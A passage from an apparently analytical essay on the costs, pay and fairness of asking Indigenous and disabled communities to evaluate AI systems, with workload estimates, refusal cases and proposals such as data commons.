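| Image rubrics, UK | 10 blind and low-vision people | Hour-long workshops | £75 |
| Image rubrics, India | 17 people from Tamil Nadu and Kerala | Hour-long workshops | 500 rupees |
| Disability photo libraries | Three organisations in Kenya and the US | About 39 days for each lead, plus members' time | Contracts with the organisations |
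| Te Hiku Media's speech collection | More than 2,500 people, for a Māori organisation | More than 300 hours of recordings | $5,000 prize for one group |

The Te Hiku figure shows why hourly pay alone is a poor measure of fairness. Spread over all the recordings, the prize came to less than $17 an hour, and every group but the winner got nothing. But people were helping a Māori broadcaster build a tool for their own language, and they kept ownership of their audio. Someone paid ten times as much to record a family story for a foreign company that could use it forever might well have had a worse deal.

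It also matters who receives the money. Paying the individuals who attend sessions leaves out a council that reviewed the test or an elder who advised by phone. A contract with an organisation can cover staff, travel and meetings, but members who donate photographs may receive nothing.

### Should pay depend on where people live?

One argument for paying participants local rates is that the same sum has different effects in different places. A payment that is modest in London might exceed several days' wages in a village in Tamil Nadu. Some people might then agree to something they would otherwise refuse, which would make their consent less free. A foreign company that pays far more than local employers could also draw teachers or nurses away from their work and cause resentment over who is invited. Lower rates also allow a fixed budget to cover more participants.

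The argument against paying local rates is that the participants are doing the same job. A drummer in Chennai who points out errors in a picture of a *mridangam* contributes as much to the evaluation as a blind person in Leeds who points out errors in a picture of a cane. The developer can use both answers in the same product and sell it at a similar price. Tying pay to local wages also carries existing inequality into the project, some of which colonial rule helped to create.

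The worry that high pay puts undue pressure on people to take part is a poor reason for low pay when the task is harmless. Few people would regret spending a well-paid hour discussing photographs of boats. The worry is a better reason for caution when a company wants restricted knowledge, but the company should first find out whether the community permits the request. Lower pay would not make an improper request acceptable, and it would put the most pressure on the people who most need the money.

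A "local" pay rate can also be misleading for Indigenous communities in rich countries. Wages may be low in a remote Arctic or Australian settlement while food, fuel and flights cost far more than in the capital. A rate based on local earnings would underpay people there, whereas one based on local prices might pay them more than city residents. Cultural knowledge also has no ordinary market wage, so a crowdworker's hourly rate is a poor guide to the value of someone's judgement if, for example, only four people can judge a story.

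On balance, the case for equal pay seems stronger where people do the same low-risk work for the same developer. Differences in living costs might justify some variation in pay, but they do not explain a gap that is still more than fourfold after adjusting for prices.

### Estimating the workload

Reasonable requests can add up. Suppose each developer asks a community for what the Community Scorers team asked of each organisation: 400 annotated photographs and 300 ratings of AI-generated images. If preparing a photograph takes five minutes and rating an image takes thirty seconds, each developer's request would take about 36 hours of work. The times per photograph and per rating are guesses, not measurements from the study.

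Photographs: 400 × 5 minutes = 2,000 minutes, or 33.3 hours

Ratings: 300 × 0.5 minutes = 150 minutes, or 2.5 hours

Total: 35.8 hours

One request therefore takes about 36 hours, nearly a working week, before any community discussion. Twenty requests would take about 717 hours, or 18 forty-hour weeks. Twenty is also an assumption, but a plausible one if several companies and universities each test image generators, chatbots and translation tools.

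Five minutes per photograph is probably optimistic. In that time someone would have to find or take the picture, get consent, explain why it is a good representation, and label up to five people or objects. The table shows how much the total depends on the assumptions. Its last row counts all the days the disability leads gave, at eight hours a day.

| Assumption | One request | Twenty requests |
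|---|---|---|
| Fast: 2 minutes per photograph, 15 seconds per rating | 15 hours | 292 hours |
| Central: 5 minutes per photograph, 30 seconds per rating | 36 hours | 717 hours |
| Slow: 15 minutes per photograph, 1 minute per rating | 105 hours | 2,100 hours |
| The leads' actual commitment: 39 days | 312 hours | 6,240 hours |

The actual commitment was almost nine times the central estimate, because the leads also learned about AI, consulted their members and helped to develop the method. Twenty projects of that size would take 780 days, or about three and a half years of full-time work. A second project would presumably go faster, since the lead would already know how image generators work. But none of the rows includes the members' own time. If the Kenyan workshop lasted eight hours, it alone took a combined 128 hours of their time.

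In the central estimate, preparing the photographs takes 93 per cent of the time, so halving the number of ratings would save only about an hour. If all twenty developers used the same library, the community would prepare the photographs only once, and the total would fall from 717 hours to about 83. Much of the burden would therefore come from duplicated requests, not from evaluation itself.

Written outputs take longer to judge than pictures. In the earlier hypothetical test of a community's stories, three members each read and rated 720 chatbot answers. At three minutes an answer, each member would work for 36 hours, for a total of 108 hours. If a developer released a new model every three months and wanted the same test each time, the three would spend 432 hours a year on it. This repeated testing is the biggest difference between AI evaluation and an ordinary research project, which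 normally ends when the researchers have their results.

### The cost of not being asked

A community that is left out of an evaluation avoids the work, but it can still be harmed by a bad system. Hawaiʻi's schools are adopting AI quickly, helped by agreements between the state and AI companies, whether or not anyone has tested the tools with Hawaiian teachers. Zhao and colleagues warn that mistranslated stories could affect how later generations understand the traditions and moral lessons in them.

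Users then do the evaluation themselves, one output at a time and without pay. Twenty-two public schools in Hawaiʻi offer Hawaiian immersion programmes. Suppose each has ten teachers who use AI, and each teacher spends ten minutes a week correcting its Hawaiian over a 36-week school year:

22 × 10 × 10 × 36 = 79,200 minutes, or 1,320 hours

That is far more than the 36 hours for one evaluation and nearly twice the 717 hours for twenty. The number of teachers and the correction time are invented, but they illustrate how a community can do a great deal of work for a developer's product without ever being consulted.

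However, an evaluation saves those hours only if it leads to a better system or persuades schools to stop using a bad one. If the company does nothing, the teachers still spend 1,320 hours on corrections and the community has lost another 36 to the evaluation. With these invented figures, one evaluation would need only about a 3 per cent chance of ending the corrections for a year to save, on average, as much time as it took. Twenty evaluations, which take 717 hours, would together need a 54 per cent chance. A community may therefore find a first request worth accepting even from a developer that seems unlikely to act, but perhaps not a twentieth.

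The calculation leaves out who does the work and who benefits. An elder may do the evaluation while a young teacher saves the time. Hours also can't measure the harm done when a story that should have stayed private is disclosed, or when an eye-screening tool gives Aboriginal patients false positives. In medicine, the harm from leaving people out may be much greater than any plausible burden of including them. That harm may be close to zero for a picture generator that few people in a community use.

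Taking part can also bring benefits other than saved time. The lead of the American dwarfism organisation said that disabled people were used to others deciding for them, and called the chance to choose their own words and images "truly a life changing opportunity". She had volunteered for the role, and her organisation had a contract and real control over its library. A crowdworker who rates pictures against someone else's definition of respect would be less likely to say the same.

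The AI studies offer little evidence on fatigue because they are usually based on one project and interviews with people who agreed to join it. Someone who ignored the invitation because she had already helped with six other projects would not appear in the results. The Australian survey covers many projects, but its respondents were mostly researchers, and most of their answers date from before AI companies began seeking communities' help on any scale. Measuring the burden of AI evaluation directly would require following the same community for several years and recording every request, including those it refused, and the hours that members spent on each.

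## When is taking part worth the cost, and what makes it fairer?

In *Indigenous Futures in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Cardona-Rivera, Alladin and colleagues (2024) describe a community's choice about whether to take part in an evaluation as a "paradox of participation". If the community gives developers material about its values and ways of knowing, it loses control of that material. If it gives them nothing, developers build their systems from what outsiders have written, and those systems continue to misrepresent the community.

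### The paradox of participation

A generative AI model learns statistical patterns from its training data, so the data limits what the model can produce. If outsiders wrote most of the texts about a Tribal Nation, the model will tend to repeat their accounts. Adding material from the Nation itself could correct this, but after a developer has trained on that material, the Nation has little say over what the model does with it. For example, a chatbot that has learned a creation story can retell it to anyone, in whatever style the user asks for. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues are especially concerned about "rhetorical sovereignty", Lyons's term for a people's right to decide its own communicative needs.

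Their chapter is a short argument written for educators, and it concerns training more than testing. Taking part in an evaluation can reveal much less of a community's knowledge than providing training data. Three elders could listen to a chatbot's version of a story, reject it and keep the real version to themselves. The developer would learn that the model was wrong but not how to correct it, which is enough if the best remedy is for the chatbot to stop telling the story. Developers can also fix some errors without a community's participation, such as putting Papuan headdresses on Aboriginal men, because the fix requires no secret knowledge.

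Some knowledge may be impossible to hand over. *An Urgent Message on Artificial Intelligence from the Kogui People* (Campbell, 2026) is a statement assembled from the words of two authorities of the Kogui, who live in Colombia's Sierra Nevada de Santa Marta. They say that they "do not come in opposition" and have something to contribute. But nobody ever wrote their knowledge down. Young people learn it from old ones by living on the mountain, and they say a recording of an elder's voice would not contain it. If they are right, no developer can obtain this knowledge by collecting more data, however well it pays.

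The Kogui authorities offer questions and judgement instead, which is closer to evaluating AI than to supplying it with data. They also describe their own way of testing claims, called *Zhátukua*, in which people competent in a particular matter consult each other. If the result brings division or damages the territory, they examine it again. The English text is a translation of a translation, so its wording may not match the original exactly.

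### Who gains from better representation?

Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, question whether communities benefit much when AI depicts them better. They imagine Thuy, a Vietnamese activist who labels photographs of cultural objects for a technology company for a single payment. Her work improves the company's image generator, which the company then puts behind a paywall. Her neighbours must pay to use it, if their internet connection is good enough.

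Other people may gain more than the participants do. Advertisers and textbook publishers can generate convincing Vietnamese scenes and may stop paying Vietnamese advisers. Accurate images also make impersonation easier. Dalal and colleagues cite media scholars who found that visibility alone does not improve people's material circumstances, though Thuy might still hope that better pictures will lead the public to treat Vietnamese people better.

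Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, made a similar complaint in November 2026. She warned that foreign companies will make money from Māori data and then sell it back to Māori, promising to tell them about their own knowledge and ancestry (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

Thuy's case is invented and does not concern an Indigenous people, so it shows how the benefits could go to others, but not how often they do. It also fits image generators better than medical tools, because an Aboriginal patient gains directly from an accurate eye-screening tool, even if the company that makes it gains more. Dalal and colleagues do not oppose taking part, but they want organisers to tell participants which benefits are likely and what those benefits depend on.

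### When does a developer need the community?

If a company cannot improve its model without a community's help, the community has bargaining power. Researchers call this power "data leverage" and a coordinated withdrawal of data a "data strike". Dalal and colleagues suggest that researchers explain this power to contributors and work out fair payment by asking how much the company would pay to avoid a strike.

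In an example with invented figures, a company hopes to sell schools a Hawaiian-language tutor for $500,000 and believes that a community body's objection would cut its chance of a sale by 20 percentage points. Avoiding the objection is worth up to $100,000 to the company, and a 36-hour evaluation at $100 an hour would cost it $3,600. But if the schools don't care what the community thinks, its approval may be worth nothing to the company.

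Developers also have a lot of material already. Researchers, governments and churches collected data about Indigenous peoples without consent, as UBC's *AI Reflections* (2025) points out, and much of it later went online, where companies can scrape it. OpenAI trained the original Whisper, its speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of web audio. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. That is at least three times as much as Te Hiku Media gathered in its 2018 campaign.

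Members of Te Hiku's Papa Reo team responded with a critique, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they asked who had given the developers access to Indigenous data and the right to make something from it and release it openly. Refusing now would be too late for those hours of audio, because anyone can keep a copy of the released model.

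However, having the data did not make Whisper good at transcribing Māori, judging by the error rate ElevenLabs reported for a later version. A company that wanted accurate Māori transcription would still have good reason to negotiate with Māori speakers, but it could also decide that too few customers would notice the mistakes.

Research on data strikes offers limited guidance here. Earlier, Vincent and others simulated strikes against recommender systems, which rely on a steady supply of new data about what users do. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies strikes in which people ask a company to delete their data. It assumes they choose the requests that would damage the model most, so its results show the most a strike could achieve. A real community could withdraw only the data it controlled. The Māori recordings made up 0.2 per cent of Whisper's audio, and removing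 them would probably have ruined its performance in Māori while barely affecting its performance in English.

Demand for smaller languages is growing. Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) describes a coalition of 60 organisations that aims to help people use AI in their own languages. Pollard's *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation among the members. But a target measured in billions favours big languages. A community of 3,000 people is one millionth of the target, so the coalition could easily meet it without them.

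Companies cannot scrape a community's judgement of an unreleased model. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, argues that developers can now build models for smaller languages much faster than qualified speakers can check them. His evidence is mostly African, but he also notes that benchmarks cover fewer than 25 of the more than 1,000 Indigenous languages in the Americas. Speakers may therefore have more bargaining power as judges than as suppliers of old recordings. However, developers can still bypass them by using an AI judge, even if its judgements are poor.

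A developer might also find one member willing to sell information that the rest of the community refuses to provide. This is a problem because information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition between sellers pushes its price towards zero, as Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) explain in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. They propose that organisations bargain for large groups of producers, such as journalists and artists, and that governments clarify when this is legal under competition law. An Indigenous nation has an advantage because it already has institutions that can decide collectively, but it still can't easily stop a member in a distant city from taking a job rating chatbot answers.

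Other researchers are less hopeful. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even publishers may have little bargaining power if AI companies can do without licences, and that better estimates of the data's value would not change that. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) finds that deals between large data holders and AI companies typically leave out the individuals who produced the data. For instance, a broadcaster could sell its archived recordings of elders without asking their families.

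A community's bargaining position is probably strongest when a school system or health service requires the community's approval, because a developer cannot get that approval by scraping the web or paying one person.

### Four kinds of refusal

*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) argues that developers should respect communities that don't want to share data or have their language digitised. It rejects the idea that refusing technology is backward, a view that stems from the Western tendency to link technology with progress. Carlson and Worrell likewise say that participants in Relational Futures who were willing to refuse AI were not rejecting technology outright. Participants worried that AI would deepen inequality in services such as welfare and health.

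A community can refuse a single project. A council might turn down one university's test because the university will not store the recordings locally, then accept another university's a month later.

A community can also refuse a topic, and a project can continue without that material. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026) examines how technology researchers could help address the crisis of missing and murdered Indigenous people. After consulting a state justice department's taskforce, the researchers chose not to analyse missing-person posters in search groups or pages in Indigenous languages, and concentrated on how people supported one another. They made these choices themselves, so the study is an example of researchers respecting refusal more than of a community exercising it.

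People can allow some uses and refuse others, as Te Hiku's licence does by forbidding surveillance. Sometimes they refuse to have a tool improved. Dalal and colleagues describe queer scholars who noticed that voice-cloning tools imitated gay speakers badly, but decided against developing a better tool because others might use it to mock or monitor gay people. An ordinary evaluation would have reported the poor imitations as a fault for the developer to fix. Indigenous evaluators might reach the same decision as the scholars about a tool that imitates elders' voices.

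Finally, a community or institution can refuse the system altogether, at least for a time. Monash University in Australia advises against currently using AI tools when engaging with Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander "knowledges, cultures or data". Its reasons are that the models learn mainly from non-Indigenous authors, some datasets include Indigenous languages and cultural expressions without consent, and the knowledge belongs within relationships and community rules that the tools do not follow. The university is working with Indigenous colleagues on how to represent and govern this knowledge in AI.

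Monash's advice is easy to follow and saves Aboriginal staff from arguing the point with every colleague. It is also so broad that, read literally, it would stop a researcher from using AI to find errors in Aboriginal patients' records or from testing what a chatbot says about Aboriginal history. An Aboriginal student might also resent a university's advice not to use AI with their own family's stories. And the advice applies only at Monash, so AI companies can keep using whatever they have collected.

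In May 2026, fifteen Mayan language activists met for three days in Chiapas, Mexico, after two online sessions on AI and accountability. Rising Voices' *Who decides if and how AI is used?* (2026) reports that they were interested in using AI to preserve their languages but unsure whether to give the models any data. A language stays alive when people speak it to each other, and a chatbot may not help them do that. The activists concluded that people should understand AI before being trained to use it, and that they should allow themselves to pause despite "narratives of inevitability". They cannot decide this for the Mayan peoples, but they reached their view after studying the subject.

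Abramovich (2024) argues that discussions of AI evaluation should take refusal seriously, and that system builders should find out how and why people refuse. Evaluators could begin by reporting how many people or communities declined to take part, and their reasons if they chose to give them.

### The fear of being left behind

Indigenous people also worry about staying out, like the Relational Futures participant who feared being left behind. Rusty Pickens, a member of the Chickasaw Nation who has worked on digital technology at the White House, compares AI's use of tribal data to earlier seizures of land and oil. Yet Spotted Elk quotes him as hoping that tribes will "assert themselves and come to the table". Her article also mentions that a Canadian television network found Indigenous language-learning books that were full of mistranslations and probably made with AI. A people that refused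 all contact with AI companies could still find such books on sale.

Indigenous Data Alliance's webinar *It's Never Going To Be A Non-Issue* (2026) presents AI as something that "won't wait for permission", which sounds like the inevitability that the Mayan activists distrust. It recommends models that run offline and small language models built from data the community controls. A community could follow both the webinar's advice and the activists' by avoiding commercial chatbots while it builds a small tool of its own.

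Being "left behind" can mean lacking a useful tool or lacking influence over it. A community's members can still use a chatbot if the community turns down an evaluation, and taking part doesn't guarantee that the developer will listen. So the fear of being left behind is a better argument for getting access to good tools than for accepting every request to test them.

A report by Kyle Turner, a Wiradjuri researcher and Paul Ramsay Foundation fellow, examines AI against Australia's 17 Closing the Gap targets, which aim to reduce Indigenous disadvantage. He would speed up the use of AI in health, education and environmental management, and adapt it for employment and housing. He would pause its use in justice and child protection until consent, cultural safety and accountability are guaranteed.

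Turner would also reject any AI project that does not shift power, benefits and decisions towards First Nations communities. This test is demanding, because a company's eye-screening tool might save patients' sight without giving their community any new power, and a clinic could reasonably want it anyway. His condition that communities keep "the right to walk away" is easier to apply. A community risks less by agreeing to start if it can leave halfway and take its data with it.

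Taking part is most clearly worthwhile when community members will have to rely on a system, its mistakes could seriously hurt them, and the test would reveal little private information. Testing a diagnostic tool often meets these conditions. Refusing is usually better when a test would expose restricted knowledge to improve a product that few members need. Many requests will fall between these cases, and the decision may then depend on the terms offered.

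### Paying people and the bodies that represent them

**Paying expert rates** means treating an elder or language teacher as a specialist consultant instead of a crowdworker. At $15 an hour, the 36-hour evaluation in the earlier workload estimate would cost about $540. At $150 an hour it would cost about $5,400, which is still little for a company that sells AI models. Dalal and colleagues also suggest licences that pay royalties for as long as a company uses the material, and they point to projects that credit community contributors as authors. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that technology researchers often deny this credit to Indigenous experts who work outside academic norms.

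Good pay makes the exchange fairer, but it does not increase the number of elders. It is also unclear how much better pay improves an evaluation. Johnson and colleagues paid very different amounts in Britain and India, but the groups judged different objects, so their study cannot show what effect the higher pay had.

**Standing funding** pays an Indigenous organisation every year, whether or not a developer has a project. It can then employ someone to answer requests, turn down duplicates and check what happened to earlier findings. By the earlier estimate, twenty requests would take about 717 hours, or roughly two-fifths of a full-time job, though one employee could not do the elders' share. Funding can also pay for time to think before any developer arrives. Two foundations supported the programme behind the Chiapas workshop, and it ended with a decision to pause.

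The best evidence for this remedy is indirect. Te Hiku has long-term funding and strong results, but its archive and audience probably helped too. An organisation that depended on an AI company for its salaries might find it hard to criticise that company. A fund with several contributors would reduce this risk.

### Asking less of each person

Communities can also divide the work into tiers of involvement, so that people can choose how much to do. *Vavanagi* (2026), which describes a community-run platform for the Hula language of Papua New Guinea, sets out a range from consultation to community governance. It also cites evidence from the Pacific that communities leading their own language documentation can produce larger and better datasets than visiting linguists do. That supports giving communities more control, although documenting a language differs from testing a chatbot.

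Tiers could save elders a lot of time. In the earlier story test, three members each spent 36 hours judging 720 answers. If younger members judged the answers first and passed only the doubtful ones to the elders, say a tenth, each elder would need 3.6 hours. This would work only if the younger members had permission to see all the stories and could recognise a doubtful answer. A developer might also treat a brief comment from someone in the lowest tier as the whole community's approval, so a report should give the number of people who took part in each tier.

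**Screening** removes the most offensive outputs before members see them. Dalal and colleagues warn that repeatedly searching for harmful outputs can damage people psychologically, and they don't want communities confined to that role. Screening passes the distress to the screeners, who need support too, and it can make a model look better than it is. If screeners remove 40 of 100 images and members accept 48 of the remaining 60, the approval rate appears to be 80 per cent, although only 48 per cent of the model's images were acceptable. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of images removed.

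### Owning the results and getting a reply

A community that **owns the results** can publish them even if a company would rather it didn't, withhold them if they reveal too much, or charge others to use them. Ownership partly addresses the complaint that companies sell a people's knowledge back to them. Dalal and colleagues cite a project on licensing African datasets in which users in richer countries might pay or face tighter conditions. Communities can also recover older data. Craig told Hill that people at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, are considering how to bring back data about their land and water and host it at the marae.

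Owning data means paying for storage, security and legal advice. A developer may also decline to take part if it cannot keep the ratings. Te Hiku looks after its own recordings and tests, but that gives it no control over Whisper.

**A binding duty to respond** addresses that weakness more directly. A contract could require the developer to answer each finding within 30 days, say what it will change, explain anything it leaves unchanged and pay for a new test after the repair. With the invented figures for Hawaiian immersion schools, a 36-hour evaluation needed about a 3 per cent chance of success to save as many hours as it took. If a duty to respond raised the chance from 2 to 20 per cent, the average saving in the first year would rise from 26 hours to 264.

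Few laws impose such a duty, so there is little evidence about how developers would behave under one. They might send polite replies and change nothing. They might also commission fewer evaluations to avoid having to reply. A customer such as a school system could prevent this by requiring both the evaluation and the reply before it buys.

### Sharing a test without giving up consent

**Shared and reusable evaluations** save more time than any other remedy here, but they seem to conflict with consent given for a single purpose. If a community agreed to let its photographs be used to test one company's image generator, a second company has no right to use them, even if that would save everyone weeks of work.

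Funders often push for unrestricted reuse of data. In a funding call for less-resourced European languages, Microsoft sought projects that would work towards "fully open-licensed datasets", according to Slator's *Microsoft's AI for Good Lab Announces LINGUA Awardees*. Under such licences, people can generally reuse the data without asking again. Smith's *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* describes an effort by Local Contexts and Creative Commons, which writes widely used open licences, to align open licensing with Indigenous data sovereignty.

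The conflict is smaller than it looks. The table uses the earlier estimates for twenty developers, who each need 400 annotated photographs and 300 ratings. It adds an assumption that each approval takes five council members two hours.

| Arrangement | Photographs | Ratings | Approvals | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty separate collections, each approved | 667 | 50 | 200 | 917 |
| One shared collection, each use approved | 33 | 50 | 200 | 283 |
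| One shared collection, four kinds of use approved | 33 | 50 | 40 | 123 |
| One shared collection, approved once for everything | 33 | 50 | 10 | 93 |

Sharing the photographs saves 634 hours even if the council considers every developer's request separately. Giving up separate consent saves only another 190 hours. So a community can keep the right to refuse any developer and still get about three-quarters of the possible saving.

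Taking part is less worthwhile if approval takes too much time. If each decision needs a two-hour public meeting of 50 people, twenty decisions take 2,000 hours of people's time, far more than the evaluation work. The community might then approve certain kinds of use in advance, such as testing school software, and meet only for unusual requests. It could also set an expiry date on approvals so that they don't outlast people's support.

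*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes assemblies for collective consent, notes that separate pieces of data can seem harmless until someone combines them. A council that reviews all twenty requests together is more likely to notice this than twenty people who each sign one form.

### Data commons and the 2026 incubator

In a **data commons**, a community decides collectively who may use its data and on what terms. Verhulst, Harris and colleagues present it as a "middle path" between being shut out of digital progress and having others take a people's knowledge without consent. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues describe a similar choice. For AI evaluation, a commons could hold one test collection, keep a record of approvals and charge developers a fee. It would need staff, secure computers and rules that members accept, and it could not retrieve material that companies had already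 scraped.

Communities may not have to build all the technology themselves. Pollard describes the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform that helps communities share cultural and language data on their own terms. A platform like this can save them the cost of creating a website, but they still have to decide who speaks for them and what to do when a user breaks the rules.

UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre, announced a programme in 2026 to help Indigenous teams plan language and cultural data commons. According to The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, the programme will choose five or six teams. They will meet in person, receive six months of workshops, mentoring and advice, and then present their proposals to possible funders. The incubator does not aim to create data commons directly. An earlier competition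 from the Open Data Policy Lab, run by Microsoft and The GovLab, offered two winners $100,000 each to develop a commons and drew more than 175 submissions. Many promising proposals were not ready for investment, so the organisers started the incubator.

The programme has some useful safeguards. Indigenous experts assess the applications, and the partners promise not to collect, store or use data about Indigenous communities. This promise matters because Microsoft develops AI and could benefit from language data. The announcement requires applications to be Indigenous-led, but the New Commons Incubator application form also admits non-Indigenous people who work closely with a community and have its support. The form labels a letter showing that support "required" in one place but describes the upload as optional in another. It also lists vetting by an expert as one possible form of evidence,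 although an expert's opinion does not establish that the community consents.

Applications closed on 14 August 2026, so the six months of support cannot finish before February 2027. A successful team will then have only a proposal and will still need a funder before a developer can use its commons for testing.
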